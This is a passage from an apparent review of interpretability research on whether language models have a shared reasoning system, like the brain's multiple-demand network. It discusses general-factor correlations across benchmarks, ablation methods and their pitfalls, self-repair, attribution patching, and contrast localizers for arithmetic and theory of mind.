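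The researchers trained the model in three stages. First, they took 3,055 reasoning examples with step-by-step solutions, had another model assign each sentence to one of the four experts, and trained each expert on the sentences assigned to it. They then froze the experts and trained the router to make similar assignments. Finally, they trained the whole model on 939,000 examples without these labels. The specialization largely survived this last stage, even though it accounted for most of the training.

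Removing the logic expert caused a large drop on two mathematics tests, while removing the social expert slightly improved the scores. Comparing harder and easier problems, a method adapted from brain research on the MD network, also identified units mainly in the logic expert. So a language model can have a separate part for formal reasoning, at least at the sizes tested, up to 3 billion parameters.

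This isn't evidence that ordinary models have such a part, because AlKhamissi and colleagues built it into this one. The model is more useful for checking search methods, since researchers know in advance which expert a search for MD-like units should find. The logic expert also isn't a fully shared reasoning system, because the design assigns social reasoning to a different expert. Only removing the language expert substantially hurt performance on every benchmark. The model consistently used that expert in its early layers, so the broad damage may have come from the model failing to process the questions.

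### The general factor

The general factor that psychologists find in people's test scores also appears across language models. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, collected scores on 12 tests for 591 models. The table gives the correlations between four of the tests. A correlation of 1 would mean that scores on two tests rise and fall together perfectly across models, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

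| | Math word problems | Everyday events | European history | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math word problems | 1 | | | |
| Everyday events | 0.58 | 1 | | |
| European history | 0.68 | 0.79 | 1 | |
| Health | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 1 |

Every correlation is positive, so a single number for each model, its score on the general factor, can predict much of its performance on all four tests. Each test has a loading λ, which is its correlation with the factor. If the factor is all that two tests have in common, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings:

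r₁₂ = λ₁λ₂

Across all 12 tests, the average loading was 0.81, and the factor explained about 66 percent of the variation in scores. In people, the figure is usually 40 to 50 percent. Part of the difference comes from test length, because a test with thousands of questions has little random error. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell from 0.73 to 0.63, still higher than the 0.45 to 0.50 typical of people.

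An earlier paper, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023), analyzed only 29 models and found three related factors: comprehension, reasoning and language modeling. The comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's parameter count, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

Newer studies again find one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found a single factor that accounted for 75 percent of the variation. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research group Epoch AI, used a more varied set of benchmarks and found a weaker main factor, which accounted for about half the variation. A second, much smaller factor separated Anthropic's Claude models of 2024 and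 2025 from their rivals. The Claude models did relatively well at operating software and relatively badly on vision and advanced mathematics.

### Why a general factor does not require a shared part

A general factor describes differences between models, so it can't show how any one of them works. Suppose arithmetic and reasoning about beliefs use separate machinery, but more training improves both. A model's arithmetic score is then T + a and its belief score is T + b, where T is the effect of training and a and b are unrelated influences on each skill. If T has a variance of 3 across models, and a and b each have a variance of 1, the two scores have a correlation of 0.75. That is as high as the correlations in real data, yet ablating the arithmetic machinery in any of these models would leave its reasoning about beliefs intact.

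Such common causes do exist. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and parameter count, so size alone could account for about 29 percent of the variation in the factor. Larger models also tend to be newer and to have more and better training data. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, but cautions that the result depends heavily on the range of models included. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two the same way. Comparing models of similar size and age would remove much of this effect.

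Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for its main dimension. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks. In a "contingent" world, developers improve many separate abilities because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Epoch AI treats the Claude dimension as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding and software tasks did not produce models that were exceptional at math at the time. Even in a deep world, the underlying ability might be spread through the whole network, so researchers would have no particular part to ablate.

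An older objection shows that a general factor can arise even without a common cause such as training. In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out that tests will correlate if each draws on many small, independent elements and their selections overlap. For elements of equal importance, the correlation between two tests is

r = s / √(mn)

where m and n are the numbers of elements that the two tests use, and s is the number they share. Imagine three elements and three tests. Test A uses elements 1 and 2, test B uses 2 and 3, and test C uses 1 and 3. Every pair of tests has a correlation of 1/2, and a single general factor with a loading of 0.71 on each test would reproduce these correlations exactly. But no element contributes to all three tests.

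The same thing can happen on a larger scale. If each of 12 tests drew on a random 73 percent of a model's elements, the average correlation would be about 0.73, the figure Ilić and Gignac found, but only about 2 percent of the elements would contribute to all 12 tests.

Thomson's account predicts different ablation results from an account in which all reasoning depends on a single shared part. In the three-test example, disabling element 1 would impair tests A and C but not B, whereas disabling a shared part would impair all three.

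## What ablation can and cannot show

Ablation can test predictions that routing records and test scores leave open, because it changes the model instead of only observing it. As in a lesion study, if a model solves a problem but fails once a researcher disables one part, then the model needed that part. The failure doesn't show what the part does, just as a radio falling silent without its battery doesn't show that the battery tunes the station.

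### Zero, mean and counterfactual ablation

Ablation methods differ in the value they substitute for a part's activity. The part can be a neuron, an attention head or a whole block. In the table, a(x) is the part's activity on problem x, and x′ is a slightly altered version of x that has a different answer.

| Method | Replacement | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | a(x) → 0 | Can the model do the task if this part adds nothing at all? |
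| Mean ablation | a(x) → ā, the average of a over a reference set of texts | Does the task depend on how this part's activity varies from text to text? |
| Counterfactual ablation | a(x) → a(x′) | Does this part carry the information that distinguishes x from x′? |

Suppose a neuron's activity is 7 when a model is asked which month is six months after August, 5 when it is asked which is five months after, and 6 on average over many questions about dates. On the first question, zero ablation sets the neuron to 0, mean ablation to 6 and counterfactual ablation to 5. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, treats activity as an average plus a variation around it, here 7 = 6 + 1. Zero ablation removes both terms, but mean ablation removes only the variation. Mean ablation therefore has no effect on a part with constant activity, even if the model's answers depend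 on that part.

Counterfactual ablation usually does the most damage because it removes information and inserts information that belongs to a different answer. Han and colleagues used each method to ablate the same neurons in Qwen2.5-32B, the ones most important for one formal reasoning task, and measured accuracy on the other formal tasks. Accuracy fell by 32.9 points with counterfactual ablation, 8.0 with mean ablation and 6.2 with zero ablation. The size of a drop therefore means little unless one knows which method produced it.

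### Reading the results

The invented results below show a model's percent accuracy on two reasoning tasks and one fluency test after a researcher ablates three different sets of neurons.

| Ablated set | Month problems | Belief problems | Writing grammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 90 | 98 |
| Set A | 40 | 45 | 97 |
| Set B | 40 | 89 | 97 |
| Set C | 35 | 40 | 30 |

Ablating set A impairs both kinds of reasoning but leaves fluency intact, as one would expect if the model had a shared reasoning system. The result for set B suggests machinery used only for arithmetic. To argue for separate systems, the researcher would also want a set whose ablation impairs belief problems and spares month problems. Ablating set C causes a general breakdown. A model that can't write a sentence will fail at almost any task, so its errors on the reasoning tasks aren't evidence about reasoning.

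Even the result for set A could come from two separate systems. The set might contain some neurons that serve only month problems and others that serve only belief problems, and ablating them together would impair both tasks, just as ablating one shared system would. The researcher can check by dividing the set and ablating each part separately. If the set is a mixture, some division will produce a subset whose ablation impairs only one of the tasks.

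A large part of a model is likely to contain neurons that different tasks use. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) identified the parts that mattered most for each of six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. When those parts were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, ablating the ones for one task lowered performance on the other tasks almost as much as on that task. When the parts were individual neurons, ablating a task's own neurons lowered performance far more than ablating another task's, for most tasks. Two tasks can need the same MLP block, or the same expert, but different neurons within it.

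### Activity outside the normal range

An ablation can replace a signal with a misleading one instead of removing it. Suppose a neuron's activity is 3 when the model reads a true statement and 1 when it reads a false one. Setting the activity to 2 would not indicate either. Setting it to 0 puts it below the normal value for false statements, so later layers receive an exaggerated signal of falsehood even when the statement is true.

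Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give a formula for how far a replacement value v moves such a signal:

λ = 2(m − v) / (a(x′) − a(x))

Here m is the midpoint between the two normal values. A dose λ of 1 leaves the signal unchanged, 0 removes it, and −1 swaps it for the opposite one. For a true statement in the example, m is 2 and v is 0, so λ = 4 / (1 − 3) = −2. Zero ablation pushes the neuron in the same direction as a complete swap, but twice as far from the midpoint. For a false statement, λ is +2, so the ablation strengthens the correct signal.

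Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the two kinds of harm deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information that the part carried. Spoofing is the harm done when the replacement value causes later layers to process the input as if it were something else, or something absent from training. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant value that does the least damage. They tested this method on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For a typical part, the best constant did 11 percent as much damage as zero ablation and 33 percent as much as mean ablation. Any constant removes all the information that the part carries about the input, so the extra damage from zero and mean ablation must come from spoofing.

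Zeroing a part can disrupt the model's performance on a task even when the part is irrelevant to that task. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that every part writes to the same residual stream, so removing one part's output can disturb later parts that do matter. Mean ablation is less likely to have this effect because it keeps the part's average contribution.

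Gentler methods have a drawback too. In *Thinking Sparks!*, mean ablation lowered scores from roughly 60 to 50 both for heads linked to reasoning and for heads already present in the base model, so it hardly distinguished the two groups. The best protection is to use several methods and see whether the pattern holds. With all three methods Han and colleagues used, the neurons they had selected for a domain mattered more for tasks in that domain than for tasks in others.

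### Backup parts and counterweights

Models often lose less than expected when researchers ablate an important part. In GPT-2 Small, a few attention heads copy the right name into the answer for sentences like the one about Mary and John. When researchers disabled those heads, other heads did more of the copying. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar effect between whole layers of Chinchilla 7B. When the researchers knocked out one attention layer, another layer's effect on the answer increased.

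In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda then looked for this "self-repair" in ordinary text instead of a single task. They report it in many later layers of several models, though the repair was incomplete and its extent varied between attention heads. They point out that self-repair makes important parts look unimportant in ablation studies.

Ahmad and colleagues asked whether the compensating parts switch on after the damage or were already at work before it. They gave four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters statements to judge as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the preference for the right answer. The researchers weakened and then reversed the signal in these neurons step by step, and measured how much each of 81 units in later parts of the model contributed to the answer. The contribution E of most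 units followed a straight line:

E = c + γλ

Here λ is the dose, and c and γ are constants for each unit. Of the 81 units, 68 had a steady slope, whereas a backup that switched on only after a failure would show a flat line followed by a sudden rise. For 52 of the 68, γ was negative, meaning they supported the right answer more, or opposed it less, as the main signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 units counterweights.

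A counterweight can look like a repair. Suppose the main neuron adds 5 points to the right answer and a counterweight that responds to it subtracts 2, for a total of 3. Removing the main neuron's signal also removes the subtraction, so the total falls to 0. The ablation lowers the total by only 3 points, although the neuron was contributing 5 and no other part has taken over its function.

This explains self-repair well in the cases the researchers tested, but those cases are narrow. The main experiment used one task with a one-word answer, and the researchers chose units linked to words for truth or falsehood. When they went back to the name task in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the straight line. True duplicates may still exist elsewhere. In some mixture-of-experts layers, as described in the previous section, removing most of the active experts at one position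 made little difference.

Ablation could miss a shared reasoning system if a model had duplicates of it and either was enough, because removing one would change nothing. Researchers can respond by ablating several candidates together, or by checking whether a part becomes more important once another has been removed. They can also test whether a part is sufficient by copying its activity from the original problem into an altered version. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), by Heimersheim and Nanda, explains that copying in this direction shows which parts are sufficient, while copying in the other direction shows which are necessary. Each duplicate would be sufficient but not necessary, so only the test of sufficiency would detect it.

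### Models that fail after any damage

Some models are so fragile that almost any ablation ruins their performance. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave four models problems such as "A is True, B is False" and asked whether "not A or not B" was true. They sorted attention heads by roles such as marking clause boundaries, gathering information within a clause, and looking up truth values. They then mean-ablated 8 to 64 heads with a given role and compared the damage with that from ablating random heads outside the selected group.

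In the two Qwen3 models, ablating heads with a role hurt accuracy much more than ablating random heads, as one would hope. In Mistral-7B, ablating as few as eight selected heads cut accuracy on the test problems from 99 percent to below 50 percent. Ablating random heads also damaged Mistral badly, so this drop is not strong evidence that the selected heads do the logic. Chen and colleagues describe the model as globally sensitive.

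With the facts stated first, Llama-3.1-8B had an accuracy of only 60 percent before ablation. This dropped to about 55 percent whichever role the researchers ablated and however many heads they removed. These uniform scores suggest that the model had started giving the same answer to every question. Once accuracy has reached this floor, researchers can't use it to tell whether one role matters more than another.

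The remedy is to subtract the effect of random damage. Li and Subramani do this with a measure of necessity:

necessity = (accuracy after random ablation − accuracy after target ablation) / accuracy with no ablation

The random set has the same number of parts as the target set and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. Suppose a model scores 80 percent when intact and 30 percent after the target ablation. If random ablation leaves it at 75 percent, necessity is (75 − 30)/80, or 0.56. If random ablation lowers it to 35 percent, necessity is only 0.06. A stricter control would also match how active the parts are, because random neurons are often nearly inactive, and ablating the target set can easily do more damage than removing them.

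### Tasks of unequal difficulty

An ablation can damage two tasks equally but appear to affect only one, because the model began with a smaller margin between the right and wrong answers on that task. Suppose a model scores the right answer 4 points above the wrong one on a month problem, but only 1 point above it on a belief problem. An ablation that lowers both margins by 2 leaves the month problem correct (4 − 2 = 2) and the belief problem wrong (1 − 2 = −1). Measured by accuracy, the ablation appears to impair only reasoning about beliefs, even though it lowered both margins equally.

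Researchers can choose tasks on which the intact model does about equally well. Han and colleagues' domain averages ran from 81 to 85 percent, so a large difference in difficulty is less likely to explain their results. Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal margins, however, so reporting the margins also helps. A double dissociation guards better against this problem, because greater fragility in one task can't explain both halves of it.

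A larger drop on harder problems may also be a real effect, and partly what researchers are looking for, since an MD-like system should matter more for those problems. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that in late layers, the models' answers depended more on the words that stated the facts when the problem used a rule that was harder for the models. The correlation averaged 0.45 across models and prompt orders. To tell greater reliance from greater fragility, one could adjust a random ablation until it hurts performance on easy problems as much as the candidate ablation does. If the candidate ablation still hurts performance on hard problems more than the random one does, fragility is a poor explanation.

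### The Donkey Kong transistor

Precisely disabling parts of a well-understood machine can still lead to the wrong conclusion about what those parts do. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience methods to a simulation of the chip that ran early Atari video games. They disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

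Losing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on the three games, and losing any one of 1,560 stopped all three. The remaining 385 affected some games but not others, and some were necessary for only one. Transistors carry out simple operations such as adding binary digits, and a game fails without a particular transistor if its program needs that operation. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might wrongly conclude that a transistor necessary only for Donkey Kong was specialized for that game.

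The 1,560 transistors that every game required are just as easy to misread. A chip has to fetch and decode instructions whatever program it runs, so transistors can be necessary for every game without being a general game-playing system. Similarly, every task may depend on the parts of a language model that read the input, even if those parts do no reasoning.

Jonas and Kording suggest that the experiment would have been more informative if the chip had repeated one mathematical operation instead of running a whole game. For language models, this is a reason to use small tasks that differ in a single step. It also helps to predict a specific wrong answer, as Feucht and colleagues did when they moved the result of a sum into a question about months. A correct prediction reveals much more about what the transplanted activity represents than a drop in accuracy would.

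### A blind spot for machinery that stays on

Testing every neuron by ablation is slow, so many studies first use a quick estimate to choose which neurons to ablate. The usual estimate, attribution patching, compares two versions of a problem:

score = (a(x) − a(x′)) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the model's output changes as the unit's activity changes. A unit gets a high score only if its activity differs between the versions and the output is sensitive to that activity.

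Suppose a toy model has two units, g and s, and its output is g × s. A positive output means "February" and a negative one means "January". The original question asks which month is six months after August, and the altered one changes six to five. Unit s represents the content that differs between the questions, so it is +1 for the original and −1 for the altered version. Unit g is 1 whenever answering a question requires working something out, so it is 1 for both. The gradient of the output with respect to g is s, and the gradient with respect to s is g, so both gradients are 1 on the original question.

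| | Unit g | Unit s |
|---|---|---|
| Activity on the original question | 1 | 1 |
| Activity on the altered question | 1 | −1 |
| Difference | 0 | 2 |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Score | 0 | 2 |
| Output after zero ablation | 0 | 0 |
| Output after mean ablation | 1 | 0 |
| Output after counterfactual ablation | 1 | −1 |

The model needs both units. Setting g to zero makes the output 0 for either question, so the model can only guess. Yet g has a score of 0, so a researcher who ablated only the highest-scoring units would never test it. Mean ablation over the two versions and counterfactual ablation would also fail to show that the model needs g, because both replace its value of 1 with 1.

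Now suppose that belief problems use the same unit g but a different content unit, t. The high-scoring units would be s for one task and t for the other, so the tasks would appear to have separate machinery, even though zeroing g would destroy performance on both. The method can still detect shared machinery that carries changing content, because s would score highly in both tasks if it served both. A lack of overlap is therefore evidence against shared content units, but only weak evidence against shared parts that stay equally active in both versions.

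A more accurate estimate would not solve this problem. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) and *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) address a different error, which arises because the gradient describes the effect of a very small change and can mislead when the actual change is large. Their corrections bring the score closer to the true effect of swapping a unit's activity between the two versions. For g, that effect is zero because its activity is the same in both versions.

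Zero ablation of every unit would find g, but this method is the most prone to spoofing. If a unit matters under zero ablation but not under the other methods, it could be part of a shared reasoning system, or it could play no part in reasoning but disrupt later layers when set to zero. A third kind of text can help distinguish these cases. Suppose g's activity falls to 0 when the model copies a sentence. Comparing the original question with the copying task gives g a score of (1 − 0) × 1 = 1, and replacing its activity with the value from copying makes the model fail. Spoofing is then a less likely explanation, because g takes that value in normal operation. The comparison is less reliable when the texts are poorly matched.

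## Finding units by comparing hard and easy problems

A localizer is a pair of matched conditions used to find the regions or units whose activity differs between them. Neuroscientists, for example, find the MD network by comparing brain activity during hard and easy tasks. Researchers can make the same comparison in a language model, then ablate the units that respond more to the hard tasks.

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) compared hard and easy arithmetic problems in *The LLM Language Network*. Their 100 hard problems add or subtract two numbers between 100 and 200, such as 151 + 192. Their 100 easy problems use numbers from 1 to 20, such as 7 + 15. They define a unit as one entry of the residual stream at the output of one layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 4,096 entries each, or 131,072 units.

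For each problem, the researchers averaged every unit's activity over all the tokens, which gave each unit 100 values for hard problems and 100 for easy ones. They then ranked the units by Welch's t, which measures how reliably two sets of values differ:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m is the mean, s is the standard deviation and n is the number of problems, with 1 marking hard problems and 2 marking easy ones. If a unit averages 0.6 on hard problems and 0.5 on easy ones, with a standard deviation of 0.2 on both, its t is 3.5. A unit that averages 3 on hard problems and 2 on easy ones, with a standard deviation of 5 on both, has a t of only 1.4, although the difference is ten times as large. Units with consistent differences can therefore rank above units with larger but more variable ones, whatever causes the differences.

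Finally, the researchers ablated the top 1 percent of units (1,310 in Llama-3.1-8B) and compared the damage with the damage caused by ablating random sets of the same size.

### Language units in every model, MD units in few

The method works well for language. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared 240 sentences with 240 lists of nonwords and found units that responded more strongly to sentences in all 18 models they studied. Ablating these units in ten of the models lowered the average score on three sets of language tests from 73 to 45, while ablating random units lowered it only to 71. Without its language units, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating "fool", but it finished the sentence correctly after a random ablation.

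The ablation impaired more abilities than damage to the human language network does, which leaves much of a person's reasoning intact. AlKhamissi and colleagues note that a model without its language units can't understand the input, so it fails at any task given in words. Han and colleagues ablated MLP neurons instead and found that reasoning largely survived. The type of unit may explain some of the difference. Every MLP neuron and attention head can write to any entry of the residual stream, so zeroing one entry removes a little of what many neurons and heads have contributed.

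To test the MD units, AlKhamissi and colleagues ran ten models of up to 13 billion parameters on MATH, a set of 4,914 four-option questions in five levels of difficulty. Average accuracy was 37.5 percent before ablation, 35.7 percent after ablating random units and 34.3 percent after ablating the MD units. Choosing units with the localizer rather than at random lowered scores by a further 1.4 points in mathematics, compared with about 26 points in language.

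An MD-like system should matter more for harder questions. The researchers report this pattern in three of the ten models: Phi-3.5-Mini, Llama-2-13B and Gemma-1.1-7B. Their detailed scores give it less support. The table shows how many more points of accuracy each model lost when the researchers ablated MD units than when they ablated random ones.

| Model | Accuracy before ablation | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (hardest) |
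|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 40% | 11.6 | 11.2 | 7.6 | 8.9 | 8.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 29% | −1.6 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 37% | 1.6 | 1.5 | 4.7 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 36% | −0.9 | −0.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | −1.3 | 1.5 | −0.1 | −1.5 | −0.9 |

In Phi-3.5-Mini, the MD units clearly mattered, but the extra damage was greatest on the easiest questions. This may be partly a floor effect, because the model answered only 32 percent of the hardest questions correctly before ablation and would get 25 percent by guessing. Llama-2-13B was barely better than guessing even before ablation. The extra damage rose with every level of difficulty only in Mistral-7B, which isn't one of the three models, and the rise was small enough that it could be chance.

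The two Qwen models were the best at MATH, and in both, random ablation did as much damage as MD ablation. Qwen2.5-3B's score fell from 49 percent to about 40 percent with either ablation. This makes it hard to argue that the weak results come only from models too poor at mathematics to have an MD-like system.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also looked for units specialized for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. They compared ten stories in which a person has a false belief with ten in which a photograph, map or sign is out of date. The results again varied, with evidence of specialized units in four of the ten models. In Qwen2.5-3B, ablating the selected units lowered accuracy on false-belief questions from 82 to 77 percent, but ablating random units lowered it to 47 percent.

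Comparing hard and easy problems did identify the logic expert built into the model in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, so the approach can work. Ordinary models may have no separate part like this, or comparing hard and easy arithmetic problems may be too crude a method to find it.

### When the control units do more damage

A larger test gave worse results. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) covered 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, which also accept images. The models had 3 to 90 billion parameters. The researchers used the same arithmetic problems and 20 stories. They zeroed 1 percent of units at a time, choosing those with the highest t, those with the lowest t, or a random selection, which they redrew 15 times.

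The researchers then tested the models on three mathematics benchmarks, two of which include images, and three collections of stories about false beliefs. Ablating the top units did not do significantly more damage than ablating the controls. On MATH, ablating the "bottom" units, which the researchers describe as the least active, did significantly more damage than ablating either the top units or random ones.

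Jamaa and colleagues also found that ablating the arithmetic (MD) units lowered accuracy on all three collections of belief stories more than ablating the theory-of-mind units did.

### A failed localizer or a general system?

Jamaa and colleagues treat the last result as a further reason to doubt the method. A working localizer should find the units that matter most for its intended task. If arithmetic units matter more for belief tasks than belief units do, perhaps neither set has much to do with its task.

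The arithmetic contrast has 100 problems in each condition, while the belief contrast has only ten stories. For the same real difference in activity, t would be about three times as large with 100 items as with ten, so chance has much more influence on which units the belief contrast selects. The set of theory-of-mind units could therefore be close to a random sample.

The answer format is another possible cause, as in the study of the Standing Committee, because all six benchmarks required the model to answer with an option's letter.

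The same result could also be evidence for an MD-like system. Such a system should matter in many domains, so we would expect ablating it to impair reasoning about beliefs. It would be more general than the human MD network, since people seem to rely on a separate network for theory of mind.

On this reading, ablating the MD units should also have hurt mathematics more than ablating random units, but it didn't. That favors the view that the localizer failed. The argument is weaker because the bottom units did not behave like a proper control. Zeroing units that have no role in mathematics should do little harm, but zeroing the bottom units did the most.

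Jamaa and colleagues ranked units by signed t, so the units at the bottom are those whose activity was most reliably lower on hard problems. These units were probably not inactive, since an inactive unit would have a t near zero and fall in the middle of the ranking. Activity in the residual stream can also be negative. Under the researchers' formula, a unit that goes from −2 on easy problems to −6 on hard ones has a strongly negative t and lands at the bottom, although it responds three times as strongly to the hard problems.

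The top and bottom groups could therefore be two halves of one system that respond to difficulty with opposite signs. If so, the damage from zeroing the bottom units would be evidence for a shared system, and the effect of the top units on beliefs could reflect real sharing. Or both groups could respond to something trivial, such as the length of the numbers, and the damage could come from zeroing units that later layers need for other reasons. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities. Zeroing units with a t near zero would help, as would checking whether the ablated models can still copy a sentence or pick a named option.

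### What else differs between 7 + 15 and 151 + 192

The hard problems differ from the easy ones in much more than the effort they require. In AlKhamissi and colleagues' example, each problem comes with its answer, as in "Question: Solve 151 + 192? Answer: 343", so the average over all tokens includes many positions where the model is only processing text it was given. Any unit that reliably responds to longer numbers can get a high t-value.

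Suppose a model splits numbers into single digits, and the rest of the prompt takes up seven tokens. "7 + 15 = 22" contains five digits and "151 + 192 = 343" contains nine. A unit that is 1 on every digit and 0 elsewhere averages 5/12, or 0.42, on the easy problem and 9/16, or 0.56, on the hard one. It would look like an MD unit even if it only recognized digits. Other models store a number such as 151 as one token. The two problems then have the same length, but 151 is rarer than 7 in ordinary text, and a unit could respond to rarity instead.

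Problems that are harder for people may not be harder for a model. Before any ablation, Llama-3.1-8B answered 40 percent of the easiest MATH questions correctly and 39 percent of the hardest. Qwen2.5-7B got 98 percent of false-belief questions right but only 42 percent of true-belief questions, where the character has seen everything that happened. People usually find false beliefs harder. In models like these, whether the damage from ablation grows with the official level of difficulty would not clearly show whether the model has an MD-like system.

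A better measure of difficulty would come from the model's own behavior, such as its accuracy. For models that reason in writing, *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) suggests treating the written reasoning as a proxy for computational effort. This wouldn't work as well for reasoning that a model doesn't write out.

Another problem arises when the hard and easy problems differ in subject as well as difficulty. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) compares multi-step arithmetic with stories that require simple social or physical inferences, and finds 586 units that respond more strongly to the arithmetic. Some may respond to difficulty and others to numbers. The comparison also makes a shared reasoning system harder to find, because a unit that helped equally with arithmetic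 and social inference would be active in both conditions and have a t-value near zero.

### Reasoning about minds and keeping track of boxes

*On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) avoided several of these problems. It tested whether language models use the same units for theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning, which is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as with irony. Its localizers compare reasoning about minds with closely related tasks, so the study tests whether domains share units, but not whether those units respond to difficulty.

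The researchers had GPT-5 write 1,400 short items based on brain-imaging studies. In some pairs of items, the story was identical and only the question changed. For example, a computer glitch turns a fair offer of money into an insulting one, and the other player rejects it. The question is either what that player believes about the offer or how much money the player ends up with. The researchers recorded activity at the last token before the answer, when the model should be closest to using the relevant information.

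They built eight localizers from these items and applied them to 20 models from four families. As a control, they ablated the same number of units with t-values close to zero. For most localizers, the units selected with 90 percent of the items still responded differently on the remaining 10 percent.

Ablating the theory-of-mind units lowered performance by 0.25 on theory-of-mind tasks and 0.30 on pragmatics tasks, on the scale of the researchers' statistical model. These drops were only 0.06 and 0.07 larger than those from ablating the control units, which caused roughly three-quarters as much damage. For only three of the eight localizers did ablating the units they found do more damage than ablating the controls: two versions of a localizer about beliefs and desires, and one about money games. Ablating the money-game units had the largest effect and was the only ablation that clearly lowered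 scores on general language tests.

Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence for shared units suggestive, which seems right. The extra damage is small but appears in both domains, and the controls are much better than in the earlier studies. The evidence that the units are specific to social reasoning is weaker, because the effect on pragmatics was not reliably larger than on general language ability.

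Their follow-up tests are more relevant to a shared reasoning system. In 13 of the models, they measured how the same ablations affected entity tracking and analogies. Entity tracking here means keeping track of what is in each of several boxes. The analogy tasks included choosing which of two stories better matches a third. For most localizers, the ablations impaired entity tracking more than any other task. The effect on analogies was smaller or less consistent.

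This fits the lookbacks that Prakash and colleagues traced, which connect a person, a container and a drink. Units that track those connections would help with false-belief tasks and with tasks about boxes that involve no people. They would be shared across domains, though analogies seem to depend on them less. They might also be used for reading a story rather than reasoning about it. Another possibility is that entity tracking could be more fragile than the other tasks.

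### What a better localizer would include

The main lesson from brain research is to test units on tasks that were not used to select them, as Fedorenko and colleagues did with their voxels. AlKhamissi and colleagues chose MD units with arithmetic and tested them on one mathematics benchmark, so even a clear success would have shown only that the units matter for mathematics.

Jamaa and colleagues suggest adding multiplication, division, logic puzzles and memory tasks to the arithmetic contrast. Contrasts in three domains might look like this, with wording matched as closely as possible.

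| Domain | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 123 + 456, which needs no carrying | 167 + 258, which needs two carries |
| Beliefs | Say what Carla thinks is in the cup | Say what Bob thinks Carla thinks is in the cup |
| Rules | Apply one of two rules, with two irrelevant sentences added | Apply one of four rules |

A researcher would first confirm that the model does worse on the harder versions, then calculate a separate t for each domain. Averaging the t values would be a mistake, because a unit with values of 9, 0.5 and 1 has the same average as one with values of 4, 3.5 and 3, but only the second responds to difficulty in all three domains. For some of their localizers, Tsvilodub and colleagues use a stricter rule from brain imaging and score each unit by its lowest t, which would give these two units scores of 0.5 and 3.

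The same approach has already worked for grammar. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues ran localizers for 67 features of English grammar in seven models (*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, 2025). For each feature, they found units that responded consistently and that the models relied on. Different kinds of agreement, such as matching a verb to its subject, used the same units. A similar study of reasoning could localize each domain separately and then measure how much the sets of units overlap.

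The decisive test would use a domain that the researcher had not used to select the units, such as physical reasoning. If the selected units were part of a shared reasoning system, ablating them should impair performance on hard physical problems more than ablating equally active units with a t near zero. The model should still be able to repeat the facts of each problem. Like attribution patching, this test would miss parts that are equally active on hard and easy problems.

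## Finding neurons by their effect on answers

A localizer selects units by their activity, so it can pick out units that have no effect on what the model answers. Researchers can also start from the answer and trace back to the parts that influence it. With this method, they have found that closely related tasks often share parts, while tasks from different domains share few. In the largest of these studies, Han and colleagues found mostly separate neurons for language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Their result is some of the best evidence against a shared reasoning system, although the study covers only part of each model.

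### From two tasks to ten

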